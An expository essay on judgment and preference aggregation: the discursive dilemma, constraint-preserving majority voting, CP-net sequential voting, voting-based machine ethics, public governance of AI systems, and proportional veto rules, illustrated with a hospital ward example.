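- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual judgements, provided that each person's judgements are complete, consistent and deductively closed. "Complete" means that the person accepts every statement or its negation, "consistent" that they never accept both, and "deductively closed" that they accept whatever follows from the statements they accept.
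- Anonymity: the result does not depend on who holds which judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a statement depends only on the members' judgements on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

No rule that meets these conditions always produces group judgements that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

The three judges are enough to show why. Two of them accept that there was a valid contract, two accept that the defendant broke it, and two accept that these are not both true. Anonymity and systematicity together require equal treatment for statements with equal support, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept that the first two are both true, although it has just rejected each of them. The argument also holds for larger odd-numbered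 courts, because we can add pairs of judges with opposite views without changing it. In an even-numbered court, an equal split on a single statement is enough to cause a problem, because the statement and its negation then have equal support.

List and Pettit consider universal domain and anonymity hard to dispute and systematicity more controversial. They also point out that a group can avoid the problem if its members' views are structured similarly enough. Suppose the members can stand in a line so that, for each question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every question, so its judgements are as consistent as that person's. The three ward members cannot line up like this, because whoever stands in the middle opposes a measure that both of the others support.

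### Which limits a majority preserves

Many limits are safe even without such a line-up. In *Lifting Integrity Constraints in Binary Aggregation*, Grandi and Endriss say that a rule preserves a limit if the result respects the limit whenever every ballot does. They proved that when the number of members is odd and at least three, majority voting on each question preserves a limit if and only if the limit is equivalent to a list of conditions that each involve at most two answers joined by "or". "Not both a loan and an extra patient" qualifies, because it means "no to the loan or no to the patient". So does "if we take the patient, we keep the nurse". "Not all three" does not qualify, because it can't be written without joining three answers by "or".

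The short conditions are safe because any two majorities of the same group share at least one member. If the group adopted two measures that exclude each other, each would have a majority, so at least one member must have voted for both and cast a forbidden ballot. This argument does not extend to three measures, because three majorities need not have a member in common.

Conversely, suppose a limit cannot be reduced to short conditions. Then it must forbid some combination of three or more answers while allowing every smaller part of it. Three members can each depart from that combination on a different answer. Their ballots stay within the limit, but each answer in the combination still gets at least two of the three votes. In a larger group, members can repeat the same three ballots.

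Condorcet's paradox also fits this pattern. Grandi explains that a consistent ranking must satisfy "if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C", and that because this rule joins three answers, majority voting can violate it even when every voter's ranking satisfies it.

A stricter limit can be easier to preserve. If every voter supports at most one of the three measures, separate majority votes will also pass at most one, because this limit simply bans each of the three pairs. A limit of two can be broken even when every voter respects it. The hospital could therefore protect patients by lowering its limit to one, but this would also ban harmless pairs of measures.

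Ties complicate the result for groups with an even number of members. If tied measures fail, majority voting still preserves "not both" but may break "at least one of the two". If tied measures pass, it preserves the second rule but may break the first.

The ward could instead require more votes for each measure. For a limit of the form "not all k measures", Grandi and Endriss show that n members need a threshold of at least

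n − ⌈n / k⌉ + 1,

where ⌈n / k⌉ is n / k rounded up. With three measures, this means four votes out of five, or all three votes out of three. On the ward's ballots no measure would then pass, although every member wanted two. A high threshold also works against a limit that requires action. To guarantee "at least one of three precautions" in a group of five, the threshold for each precaution can be at most two votes, so no single threshold protects both kinds of limit.

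### Removing dead ends before each vote

Grandi, Luo and colleagues, in *Aggregating CP-nets with unfeasible outcomes*, keep the separate votes but check the limit between them. Each member submits a CP-net, the notation for conditional preferences. A program then works through the features of the plan:

1. Put the features in an order in which no member's preference about a feature depends on a later one.
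2. Before voting on a feature, remove every value that can no longer lead to an allowed plan.
3. Let the members vote on the remaining values, using their preferences given what the group has already decided.
4. Fix the winning value and go on to the next feature.

Suppose the preferences of the ward's members about each measure do not depend on the other two. They vote two to one to lend the nurse, then two to one to take the patient. Before the vote on checking patients less often, the program removes the "yes" option because it would complete the forbidden combination. The ward therefore lends the nurse, takes the patient and keeps its usual checks.

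This plan, P1's favourite, respects the limit, but it won only because of the order of the questions. If the question about the patient comes last, P2's favourite wins, and if the one about the nurse comes last, S1's does. Dalla Pozza, Pini and colleagues note in *Multi-Agent Soft Constraint Aggregation via Sequential Voting* that the chair usually chooses the order, perhaps putting the most important features first. In their simulations, the order did not affect how well the result satisfied the members on average. But on the ward, a chair who can guess the ballots can use the order to choose which measure to defeat.

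The program can look several steps ahead. If an extra patient requires a second nurse and none is available, it removes "yes" to the patient before the first vote, so the ward never accepts a patient it cannot staff. This is quick when each limit links two features and the links form a tree (a network without loops). With m features of up to d values each, removing the values that cannot lead to an allowed decision takes on the order of md² steps before each vote. For twenty patients with three possible plans each, that is about 180 steps per vote, or 3,600 in all, compared with about 3.5 billion possible combinations of plans.

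If the voting rules are fast to compute, the whole procedure then runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the numbers of features and members. Grandi and colleagues extend the result to networks with bounded tree-width, which have loops but remain close to a tree. In other networks, the simple check may miss a dead end. The program then has to go back and replace the winner of an earlier vote, and the search can take a very long time.

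### When ordinary voting is enough

If members' preferences fit the limits well enough, the program doesn't need to remove anything. Grandi and colleagues define three kinds of fit between one member's CP-net and the limits:

- Top consistency: the member's favourite plan is allowed.
- Local consistency: in every line of the CP-net, if the stated circumstances can still lead to an allowed plan, they still can after adding the value the member prefers.
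- Dependency consistency: whenever the limits link two features, directly or through other features, one of the two affects the member's preference about the other.

Suppose the ward must decide whether to take an extra patient, call in another nurse and cancel tomorrow's training. An extra patient requires the nurse. Calling her in requires cancelling the training, because she teaches it and would need to rest. The members have these preferences:

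| Member | Take the patient? | Call in the nurse? | Cancel the training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Yes | Yes | Only with both the patient and the nurse |
| P2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| S1 | No | No | No |

All three favourite plans are allowed. P1 wants to accept the patient, call in the nurse and cancel the training. P2 wants only the nurse and the cancellation, and S1 wants no changes. Yet if the group votes on these choices in order, it rejects the patient, calls in the nurse and keeps the training, each by two to one, and this combination breaks a limit.

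Top consistency is therefore not enough when preferences are conditional. P1's CP-net is not locally consistent because P1 would keep the training if the nurse came in but there was no extra patient. S1's CP-net is locally consistent because each "no" is possible by itself. But it isn't dependency-consistent, because S1 wants to keep the training whether or not the nurse comes in.

A member whose CP-net is both locally consistent and dependency-consistent must also be top-consistent. We can build the member's favourite plan one feature at a time, starting with those that don't depend on others. Local consistency ensures that each new value is compatible with the features that influence it. Dependency consistency ensures that the limits don't link it to any other feature already chosen. The plan therefore stays within the limits at every step, so the member's favourite is allowed.

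Ordinary majority voting in sequence always gives an allowed plan if every member's CP-net is both locally consistent and dependency-consistent, and every limit concerns a pair of yes-or-no features. If no member has conditional preferences, top consistency is enough, by the result on short conditions. Neither guarantee covers the ward's "not all three" limit, because it involves three features.

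In the training example, the program would remove "keep the training" before the last vote, so the ward would call in the nurse and cancel the training, although P1 and S1 both preferred to keep it. P1 supported the nurse without expecting to lose the training. If P1 cares more about the training than about the nurse, P1 and S1 would both have preferred to change nothing. Members could avoid this by studying the limits before they submit their preferences. A program could also reverse the offending line in P1's CP-net, as Grandi and colleagues suggest for reaching local consistency, but that would mean correcting P1's ballot.

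Sequential voting can also lose some properties of the rule used for each feature. Grandi and colleagues report that anonymity carries over to the whole procedure, but neutrality and the Pareto principle may not. A member may also get a better result by not voting.

### Voting on the premises

A court can avoid contradicting itself by voting only on the contract and the breach and letting the answers determine liability. In the example, it would find the defendant liable even though two of the three judges think the defendant is not. List and Pettit call this the premise-driven approach. It violates systematicity because the judges' own views on liability no longer count.

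The ward's program works in much the same way. The earlier features serve as premises, and the last one is a conclusion whenever the limit leaves only one answer. But a court has a legal reason to treat the contract and the breach as premises, while the ward has no comparable reason to vote on the nurse before the patient. List and Pettit acknowledge that people often disagree about which questions should come first.

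The loss can be severe, since the three employees would give up their pay rise under this approach even though none of them wants to. That result might be defensible if the group must give reasons for its decisions, as a court must. Employees deciding about their own pay could more reasonably reconsider one of the premises.

### Voting on whole packages

The ward could vote on the seven allowed packages instead of on separate questions. It would then not have to decide which question comes first, and no forbidden package could win. On the ward's ballots, however, each of the three packages with two measures gets one vote, so the ward needs a way to break the tie.

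A package can also win even though a majority disagrees with it on an individual question. Suppose two of five members want no measures, one wants only to lend the nurse, one wants to lend the nurse and take the patient, and one wants to lend the nurse and reduce the checks. "No measures" wins under plurality with two votes, although three members want to lend the nurse and lending the nurse alone is allowed.

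Rankings would provide more information. A computer can work out part of each member's ranking from a CP-net and then compare whole packages by majority. Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2018) study this method, which they call global voting, in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*. It can be used even when the members' preferences don't fit a common order of features, for example when P1's preference about the nurse depends on the patient while S1's preference about the patient depends on the nurse.

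Lukasiewicz and Malizia show that this freedom makes computation hard, even without limits on the outcome. For CP-nets with yes-or-no features and no circular dependencies, deciding whether a majority prefers one package to another is NP-complete. Deciding whether there is any package that no other package beats by majority is harder still. It is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, so it would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve NP-complete problems instantly. Unanimous comparisons are easier in some respects. There is always a package that no other package beats unanimously, and a computer can quickly check whether one package unanimously beats all the others.

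CP-nets may also leave so many packages incomparable that they can't settle a vote. On the ward, P1 prefers the nurse and the patient to the nurse and fewer checks. P2 prefers the reverse, and S1's CP-net doesn't compare them, so neither package has a majority. The same is true of the other pairs of two-measure packages. A majority prefers only the forbidden package, with all three measures, to each of them.

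*Sequential Voting in Multi-agent Soft Constraint Aggregation* (Cornelio, Pini and colleagues, 2020) measured how much sequential voting loses by avoiding these comparisons. The simulations used 25 voters with random numerical preferences over five issues with five values each, which gives 3,125 packages. Under Borda, the average distance between the winner and the optimal outcome was 0.43 with sequential voting and 0.40 with voting on packages. Under Copeland's rule, which picks the option that wins the most pairwise contests, the distances were 0.46 and 0.41. Approval voting did about equally well either way.

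Sequential voting saved about fifty times as much computing time under Copeland's rule as under Borda, and saved none under plurality and approval. Results based on TripAdvisor data were very similar. Voting issue by issue therefore seems to make outcomes only modestly worse on average, but these averages do not show how bad the outcome can be for a particular group.

### The closest allowed package

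The ward could also choose the allowed package that differs least from the ballots. The usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of questions on which two packages give different answers. Researchers obtained such rules by taking methods for merging databases of beliefs and applying them to group judgements, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* explains.

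On the ward's three ballots, each package with two measures has a total distance of 4, so the result is again a three-way tie. With seven members, the rule can produce a single winner. Suppose three vote like P1, two like P2 and two like S1. The nurse and the patient then each have a majority of five to two, and reduced checks have a majority of four to three.

| Package | Total distance from the seven ballots |
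|---|---|
| All three measures (forbidden) | 7 |
| Nurse and patient | 8 |
| Nurse and fewer checks | 10 |
| Patient and fewer checks | 10 |
| Any single measure | 11 or more |
| No measures | 14 |

The rule keeps the majority decisions on the nurse and the patient and overturns only the narrowest majority. Voting on the issues one at a time could do worse by overturning a larger one. If the ward voted on the checks first and the nurse second, it would have to reject the patient, whom five of the seven members wanted to take.

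If the separate majorities already form an allowed package, the rule chooses it, because the majority answer to each question disagrees with the fewest ballots. Pigozzi (2021), in *Notes to Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, calls this property majority preservation. When the limit forces the group to overrule a majority, however, the rule gives every question equal weight. If the hospital replaced the question about the patient with two that always have the same answer, one about admission and one about a bed, each disagreement about the patient would count twice. The result can also be slow to compute when the limits are complicated, because finding even one allowed package may be hard, and finding the closest is at least as hard.

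Grandi and Endriss propose a version that takes less computation because it only compares the submitted ballots with each other. This average-voter rule chooses the ballot with the smallest total distance from the others, so if every ballot is allowed, the result is too. They show that only rules that always select one of the submitted ballots preserve every possible limit. But the best compromise may be a package that nobody submitted. With the ward's original ballots, the average-voter rule would adopt only two of the three measures even if the hospital lifted its limit, although each measure has a majority.

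This version also depends on every member respecting the limit. If S1 malfunctioned and voted for all three measures while P1 and P2 voted as before, S1's ballot would be the closest to the others. Its total distance from the other two ballots would be 2, while P1's and P2's would each be 3. The ward would then adopt the forbidden plan unless it had first checked the ballots against the limit.

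## Deciding what is ethical by vote

A hospital can easily write down the 24-hour rule and check a plan against it, but many moral questions have no agreed answer. Suppose the last free bed could go to a frail 80-year-old or to a 30-year-old who is less ill. Doctors and philosophers disagree about how much age should matter, so a program has no standard to apply. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues proposed using people's combined moral opinions instead. They credit Greene and colleagues with first connecting voting theory to ethical decisions by machines.

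Their example is a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. It can hit a wall and kill its three passengers, or swerve and kill an athlete and his dog, who are crossing on a red light. The method has four steps:

1. Ask many people to choose between pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a model of each person's choices that can predict how they would rank outcomes they have never seen.
3. Combine these models into one summary model.
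4. When a dilemma arises, use the summary to predict how everyone would vote on the available options, and apply a voting rule.

The third step saves time, because a car can't run a million models before it has to act. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) reports that researchers call the general approach "virtual democracy" and have also tried it on food donations and kidney exchange. These systems only choose among the options they receive, the paper notes, so a ward would still need someone to think of borrowing a bed.

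### From pairs of accidents to a decision

The data came from Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose between two possible outcomes of an accident, 13 times per session. Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people. For each outcome, they used 23 numbers to record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are in total, and how many belong to each of 20 types, such as pregnant women, female doctors and dogs.

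Each person's model has one weight for every number. Multiplying the weights by the numbers and adding up gives the person's score for an outcome. Since people are not perfectly consistent, the model adds random noise. The probability that person i prefers outcome x to outcome z is

Φ(βᵢ · (x − z)),

where βᵢ is the person's list of weights and Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. If x and z have equal scores, the person picks each half the time. If x leads by one point, the person picks x 84% of the time. The summary model takes the average of everyone's weights, and the car chooses the outcome with the highest average score.

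A hospital could do the same. Suppose it asks staff and former patients about imaginary bed decisions, and the average weights are −0.3 for each missing hour of observation, −1 for each patient moved and −0.25 for each hour an operation is late. If option C delays an operation by six hours, the scores are:

| Option | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| A: early discharge on Monday, full observation on Tuesday | −1.8 | 0 |
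| B: move a patient | −1 | −1 |
| C: postpone an operation | −1.5 | −1.5 |

B wins on Monday and A wins on Tuesday because the predicted ballots change with the facts, whereas the ward's own five ballots were the same on both days. This method works only if the hospital records the missing hours and the people it asks care about them. The weights also lower an option's score for each missing hour, but no number of missing hours rules the option out. If C were unavailable and the ward had to move two patients to avoid the discharge, B would score −2 and the patient would go home early.

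### Why the voting rule stops mattering

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of voting rule makes almost no difference with their summary model. The proof uses a property called swap-dominance. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking that puts a above b has at least as much support as the same ranking with a and b swapped.

This is a demanding property. On the ward's original ballots, A wins under all four common rules but doesn't swap-dominate B, because two members ranked the options B, A, C and nobody ranked them A, B, C.

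Suppose a swap-dominates b, but a rule picks b and rejects a. Wherever a ranking with a above b has more support than the same ranking with a and b swapped, we swap a and b on the surplus ballots. These changes only raise b and lower a, so if the rule is monotonic, meaning that extra support never hurts an option, b still wins and a still loses. But the new profile is the old one with the names a and b exchanged, so a neutral rule must now pick a. This contradiction means that when a swap-dominates b, any anonymous, neutral and monotonic rule that picks b must also pick a.

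In the summary model, an option with a higher average score swap-dominates every option with a lower one. Plurality, Borda and many other rules therefore put the highest-scoring option first or tied for first. Under Borda, the model also prevents the reversal on the ward, where removing A changed the order of B and C.

Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, studied two less demanding ideas of what makes one option better than another. Under pairwise-majority dominance, a is better than b if at least as many voters rank a above b as the reverse. Under position dominance, a is better if, for every position in the ranking, at least as many voters place a there or higher. The two can disagree, as in this example with eleven voters:

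| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

A beats both B and C head to head, each by six votes to five. But B has five first places to A's four, and nine voters place B in their top two, compared with eight for A. B therefore position-dominates A, and it wins under plurality and Borda.

Fioravanti and colleagues prove that the two ideas select the same option when voters' scores vary independently around fixed values according to any of several common distributions. They treat this agreement as a justification for choosing that option, which seems too generous because the agreement comes from the model. The summary replaces more than a million people with one average voter whose scores vary at random, and no such voter could produce the pattern in the table. Averaging has already combined the opinions before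 the car applies a voting rule.

Averaging scores is itself a rule, and it can give a different answer from a vote. Suppose two people score A one point above B and a third scores B 2.5 points above A. On average, B leads by about 0.17 points. If the hospital instead predicts each person's vote, the first two choose A 84% of the time and the third almost never does, so A gets 56% of the expected vote. The third person prevails under averaging because their score gap is larger. In this model, however, a large gap means that a person answers predictably, which may have little to do with how much they care. Averaging also treats different people's scores as comparable, which is how it escapes Arrow's theorem.

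Noothigattu and colleagues tested how often averaging changes the result. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the summary model's choice matched the Borda winner among rankings sampled from the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

Those percentages compare two ways of combining the same modelled voters, so they don't show that the models predict real people's choices. Each person gave about 14 answers, fewer than the 23 weights in a model. In a simulation with 20 voters and five options, the learned models picked the same winner as the voters' true preferences 84.3% of the time after 30 answers per voter, and 92.4% after 100. None of the tests checked whether a choice was morally right, since the method is meant for cases where nobody agrees on what is right.

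### Two reasons to trust a vote on ethics

One defence of voting is that it leads to better moral decisions. Vincent Conitzer and co-authors, quoted by Noothigattu and colleagues, suggested that combined moral views may be better than any individual's because "idiosyncratic moral mistakes" cancel out. As in Condorcet's jury theorem, this works only if people are right more often than not and their errors are fairly independent. But people who grow up in the same society share teachers, newspapers and prejudices, and adding more voters does not remove a prejudice that most of them share. In 1959, for example, Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in national elections.

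The other defence, proceduralism, holds that a decision has authority because people reached it fairly, whether or not it is correct. Jeremy Waldron defended majority voting this way in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). When people disagree about justice but have to act together, a vote gives each person's judgement equal weight. A nurse who loses a fair vote on the ward has a reason to cooperate, even if she still thinks the decision is wrong. She has less reason to accept a moral rule that a software company chose by itself.

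The philosopher David Estlund objected that if fairness were enough, the group could toss a coin. Hardly anyone would want to settle ethics that way, which suggests that people expect reasons to affect the outcome of a vote. Estlund concluded that democratic authority also depends on the procedure being better than chance at finding good answers. If he is right, a proceduralist can't ignore shared prejudice.

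Predicted votes probably also lack the authority of real ones. The Moral Machine team built its website to study how people make moral choices, and Noothigattu and colleagues only later used the answers to automate decisions. Visitors were not casting votes in any ordinary sense, and the pedestrians a car might hit may never have seen the site.

A food charity in Pittsburgh, 412 Food Rescue, offers a better case because the voters knew the work and had a stake in the result. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees compared organisations that could receive a donation. Many answered up to 100 questions, and models built from their answers predicted about 90% of their choices.

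### When the majority is wrong

The website's visitors could favour people by gender or profession, and a model of their choices would do the same. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves ask whether such features should affect who lives. A designer can easily delete these features and may well be right to do so, but the designer would then be overruling the voters on moral grounds rather than deciding by vote.

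People may also report preferences they would not act on. Yu and colleagues point out that more people want other people's cars to sacrifice a passenger to save several pedestrians than want their own car to do so. The same people could therefore favor different ethical rules when surveyed as citizens than when surveyed as car buyers.

Even when people answer sincerely, their answers can be hard to turn into weights. Rachel Freedman and colleagues asked 289 online workers to compare eight simplified types of kidney patient, and used the results to break ties between plans that matched the same number of patients with donors. If the workers chose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, the young patient got nine times the weight. Noothigattu and colleagues object that a 90% preference does not mean that treating one patient is nine times as valuable to society.

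Their main reply to worries about bad majorities is that the car consults the vote only after every technical way of avoiding the accident has failed and the law has not settled the matter. They also hope to add ethical principles over time and let the vote decide what the principles leave open. On Monday, the 24-hour limit would remove A, and predicted votes would choose between B and C. That limit protects the patient from a wrong the hospital already recognises, but nobody will have written a limit against a wrong that most people fail to see.

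### How much a minority can win

A vote that aims to represent society should presumably reflect its minorities too. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, tested whether averaging weights does this. They modelled a population of two groups, each of whose members share the same moral views, and represented each group's weights as an arrow. The wider the angle between the arrows, the more often the groups disagree. At 90 degrees, they disagree on half of all randomly drawn pairs of options.

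If both groups report honestly, the model gives these results:

| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes won by a 20% minority | Disputes won by a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 18% | 39% |
| 90° | 50% | 16% | 37% |
| 120° | 67% | 12% | 34% |
| 150° | 83% | 6% | 26% |

The minority always wins less than its share, and the shortfall is largest when the groups disagree most. Dishonest reports make this worse. If the minority is 40% of the voters and the two groups' arrows are 90 degrees apart, the majority can report an arrow tilted about 42 degrees further from the minority's, which makes the average match the majority's true view exactly. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute whenever neither group can do better by changing its report, though such a pair of reports doesn't always exist.

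Following the weights of one randomly chosen person would remove people's reason to exaggerate, and a 40% minority would win 40% of disputes on average. But it would occasionally let an extremist decide, and two identical patients could get opposite treatment. Feffer and colleagues would rather have the groups discuss their disagreement than rely on a formula alone.

Another approach is to share out a series of decisions in proportion to each group's size. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tested such rules on Moral Machine data, with models of different countries as the voters. One combined model performed much like ordinary approval voting, which suggests that it favours majority opinions. Proportional sharing suits people who want different benefits, such as music at a party, but it fits moral disagreement poorly. If 60% of voters think early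 discharge is wrong, they are unlikely to find it acceptable in two out of five disputed cases. Minorities could instead have the power to block options, which would protect them from some decisions without letting them decide other cases.

### What the designer still decides

Seth Baum argues that society has no single combined ethical view for a machine to find. The designer must decide who has standing, how to measure their views, and how to combine them. Changing who has standing can bias the result, but it can also be an improvement, as when Switzerland let women vote in national elections in 1971. GCRI's summary of his work on manipulation therefore calls for ethical judgement to tell good changes from bad ones, and considers whether AI ethics should use something other than social choice.

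K. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that voting only moves moral choices elsewhere, where they are often harder to see. They divide a machine's moral decision into three stages. The machine evaluates the options by their morally relevant features, assesses which are permissible, and then selects one and carries it out.

Their example is a program that moderates social media and has to decide whether to remove "Napalm Girl", a famous war photograph of a naked child. If historical importance matters most, the program must keep the photo. The program could instead add up points for all the relevant features, which might give removal three points and keeping the photo four. If any positive total counts as permissible, the program may then do either.

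People could vote on which features matter, on the points, on the threshold or on the photo itself, and these votes could lead to different decisions. The discursive dilemma can also arise, as it did with the three judges: each premise of the case for removal could win a majority while a majority still votes to keep the photo. Votes on moral questions can also produce cyclic rankings, just as other votes can.

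One defence of voting is that a designer who writes moral rules directly makes the same kinds of choice as one who sets up a vote, but consults fewer people. Baum and Slavkovik accept that combining people's views can help, but argue that it cannot replace moral reasoning and may hide the designer's assumptions inside a learned model. One response is to let the public decide on those assumptions too.

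### Public decisions from authorisation to runtime

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, develop this response in a general framework. They treat a deployed AI system as a social choice function, meaning an aggregation rule that selects one outcome:

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y.

X is a request, P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of n stakeholders, and Y is the system's output. For a chatbot that advises school students about degrees, the stakeholders might include education authorities, parents' associations and universities. Many current systems ignore such preferences or have no way to receive them.

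The properties that theorists require of voting rules can then be used to test the system. Few AI systems will pass every time, so Bachmann and colleagues propose counting failures. One such property, participation, requires that stating your preferences never gets you a worse result. A tester can run the chatbot with and without one university's preferences and count how often the university would prefer the answer that left them out. Anonymity, which requires treating everyone equally, is a less useful test because a system that ignores everyone would pass it.

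The unanimity test applies the Pareto principle to the available outputs, so its result depends on earlier decisions about who counts as a stakeholder and which outputs are available. If the ward's five members are the stakeholders, a system that postpones the operation (C) on Monday fails the test, because all five prefer the early discharge (A). The system passes if the patient also counts as a stakeholder and prefers C to A, or if the observation limit makes A unavailable.

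Bachmann and colleagues therefore also look for points at which the public could influence how developers build and run a system:

| Stage | What people could decide | Possible method |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Whether to permit the use, and which tests the system must pass | Elect a set of tests; take the median of proposed thresholds |
| Data | The mix of sources, and what to exclude | Divide the data among types according to people's preferences |
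| Labelling | How to label disputed examples | Vote on one label, or record the share of support for each |
| Design and training | Trade-offs such as accuracy against energy use | Vote among the designs that can do the task |
| Fine-tuning | The principles the system should follow | Elect a set of principles |
| Deployment | Whether the finished system has met its thresholds | An explicit collective decision |
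| Runtime | Which sources and principles guide its answers | Apply principles chosen in advance |

The ward could use the median to set its observation limit. Suppose five people propose 12, 18, 24, 24 and 30 hours. The median is 24, and the person who wants 12 cannot lower it by proposing zero. The same change would lower the average from 21.6 to 19.2 hours. As with the choice of a voting rule, the five people should settle the limit before they know whom it will affect.

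Bachmann and colleagues leave open who the stakeholders are and how much weight each should have. They suggest settling the weights democratically, perhaps through a council with expert advisers, but somebody must first choose the council. They know of no work on selecting tests and thresholds together, and it is unclear how people without technical training could form useful views on a model's design. Nobody has yet applied their formal model to a real system and measured its failures. They also exclude the company that controls the system from the stakeholders, since it ultimately decides what f does. Even if the tests showed that a company ignores the public, they could not force it to take the public's views into account.

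They acknowledge that a democratic process doesn't guarantee good outcomes, but they consider it necessary for meaningful control. If three of the ward's five proposals had been 12 hours, the median would have been 12 hours, and a system that passed every test would have discharged Monday's patient after 18 hours.

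## Approval thresholds and minority vetoes

Under the median rule, three of five people can set a short observation limit whatever the other two propose. A minority veto might help. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that return a set of acceptable options instead of a winner. The set may contain every option or none, and somebody chooses from it later. A hospital could use such a rule once to decide which actions a bed-planning program may take, and the program would then choose among them each night.

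Each member rates the options and also marks the ones it approves. A member who approves an option must also approve everything it rates higher. Dong and colleagues give three reasons for leaving an option out of the set:

- too few members approve it;
- accepting it would come at a disproportionate cost to a minority;
- a clearly better option is available.

Suppose each member of the ward approves every option except the one it ranks last. P1, S1 and S2 then reject B (moving a patient), and P2 and P3 reject C (postponing an operation). Nobody rejects A (the early discharge), so A has five approvals, C has three and B has two.

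### A fixed share of approvals

The simplest rule accepts every option that at least a share α of the n members approve. If s_c is the number of members who approve option c, then c passes when

s_c ≥ αn.

With α at one half, A and C pass. With α at two thirds, only A does.

Dong and colleagues prove that a rule is of this kind if and only if it has four properties:

- Independence of other options: the decision on an option depends only on which members approve it.
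- Anonymity: it doesn't matter who cast which ballot.
- Equality: if every member rates two options the same, both pass or both fail.
- Approval monotonicity: an extra approval never makes an option fail.

Independence means that the decision on each option depends only on who approves it, and anonymity means that only the number of approvers matters. Equality applies the same standard to every option. By monotonicity, if some number of approvals is enough, any larger number is enough too, so the rule must use a cut-off. A rule that rejects everything has a cut-off too high to reach.

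An approval threshold gives a group of objectors either no veto or a veto over every option. If 100 members require 90% approval, ten objectors cannot block an option that the other 90 approve, while eleven can block any option. The threshold also treats all disapproval alike, whether it comes from people who mildly dislike an option for unrelated reasons or from a united minority that ranks the option near the bottom.

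### A veto in proportion to size

*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) traces formal work on minority vetoes to Dennis Mueller. In his 1978 procedure, each member proposes one option, the group adds the status quo, and the members take turns striking out the option they like least. The one option left is nobody's least favorite. But the result can depend on who goes first, and the procedure needs exactly one more option than there are members.

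Hervé Moulin removed both restrictions in 1981 by giving vetoes to coalitions. With n voters and m options, a coalition of s members can veto ⌈ms/n⌉ − 1 options, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Suppose 100 people are choosing a meeting time. 60 of them rank the options nine, ten, eleven o'clock, and the other 40 rank them ten, eleven, nine. Majority voting picks nine, and the 40 may not come. Under Moulin's rule the 40 can veto one option, since ⌈1.2⌉ − 1 = 1, so they exclude nine. All 100 people prefer ten to eleven, and together they can veto two options, so they exclude eleven, which leaves ten. A minority of 33 could not have vetoed anything. The options that no coalition can block form the proportional veto core.

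Dong and colleagues adapt this to ballots with approvals. Under their disapproval veto core, a coalition S blocks option c if none of its members approves c and

μ(B_S(c)) > 1 − |S| / n.

Here B_S(c) is the set of options that every member of the coalition S prefers to c, μ is the share of all options in B_S(c), and |S| is the number of members in S. A coalition with 20% of the group must unanimously prefer more than 80% of the options to c, while one with 60% of the group needs only more than 40%.

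| Option on the ward | Members who disapprove | Share of options they all prefer | Share they must exceed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: early discharge | None | – | – | Passes |
| B: move a patient | P1, S1 and S2 | 2/3 | 2/5 | Fails |
| C: postpone an operation | P2 and P3 | 2/3 | 3/5 | Fails |

Only the unsafe option passes.

Dong and colleagues measure a rule's veto power as the share of options that a coalition of a given size can exclude, whatever the other members report. In a group of n members, the disapproval veto core gives a coalition of s members a veto power of s/n. Moulin showed that no rule can give every coalition more than this without sometimes excluding every option. For example, if each of three members could veto one of three options, and each ranked a different option last, no option would be left.

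Loosening the test of agreement can leave every option blocked, even if coalitions keep the same veto power. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) considers a version in which a coalition can block an option even if its members prefer different alternatives to it. If one member ranks the options a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a, the first can block c and the second can block a. Together they can also block b, because each prefers another option to it, so no option remains.

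Dong and colleagues prove that any rule that protects minorities in a few natural ways must exclude at least as much as the disapproval veto core. They assume that the rule can name a coalition responsible for each exclusion. The first protection is that, in a completely polarised group, a minority that approves nothing can exclude its share of the options, starting with the worst. The others are that a coalition's veto doesn't depend on anyone else's ballot, and that the coalition keeps its veto if a member comes to prefer more options to the blocked one or starts to approve options other than the blocked one. The proof starts from a polarised group and changes the ballots step by step until they match the actual ones, and the coalition keeps its veto throughout.

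Checking every coalition one by one soon becomes impractical, because 40 members can form about a trillion. Ianovski and Kondratev found a polynomial-time method for computing Moulin's core. They also showed that with random rankings and very many members, the core contains half of the options on average, so someone still has to choose among them. They suggest that every member wear away its lowest remaining option at the same speed until one option is left. If one member alone needs an hour to remove an option, P1, S1 and S2 finish B after 20 minutes. All five then finish C in another four minutes, leaving A.

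### Paying for exclusions

The disapproval veto core can also be described as a game in which members pool veto weight to exclude options. Each of the n members has a weight of just under 1/n, and excluding one of the m options uses up 1/m. On the ward, each member has almost 0.2 and each exclusion uses about 0.33. One member alone cannot exclude any option, two or three together can exclude one, and four can exclude two, but all five together cannot exclude all three.

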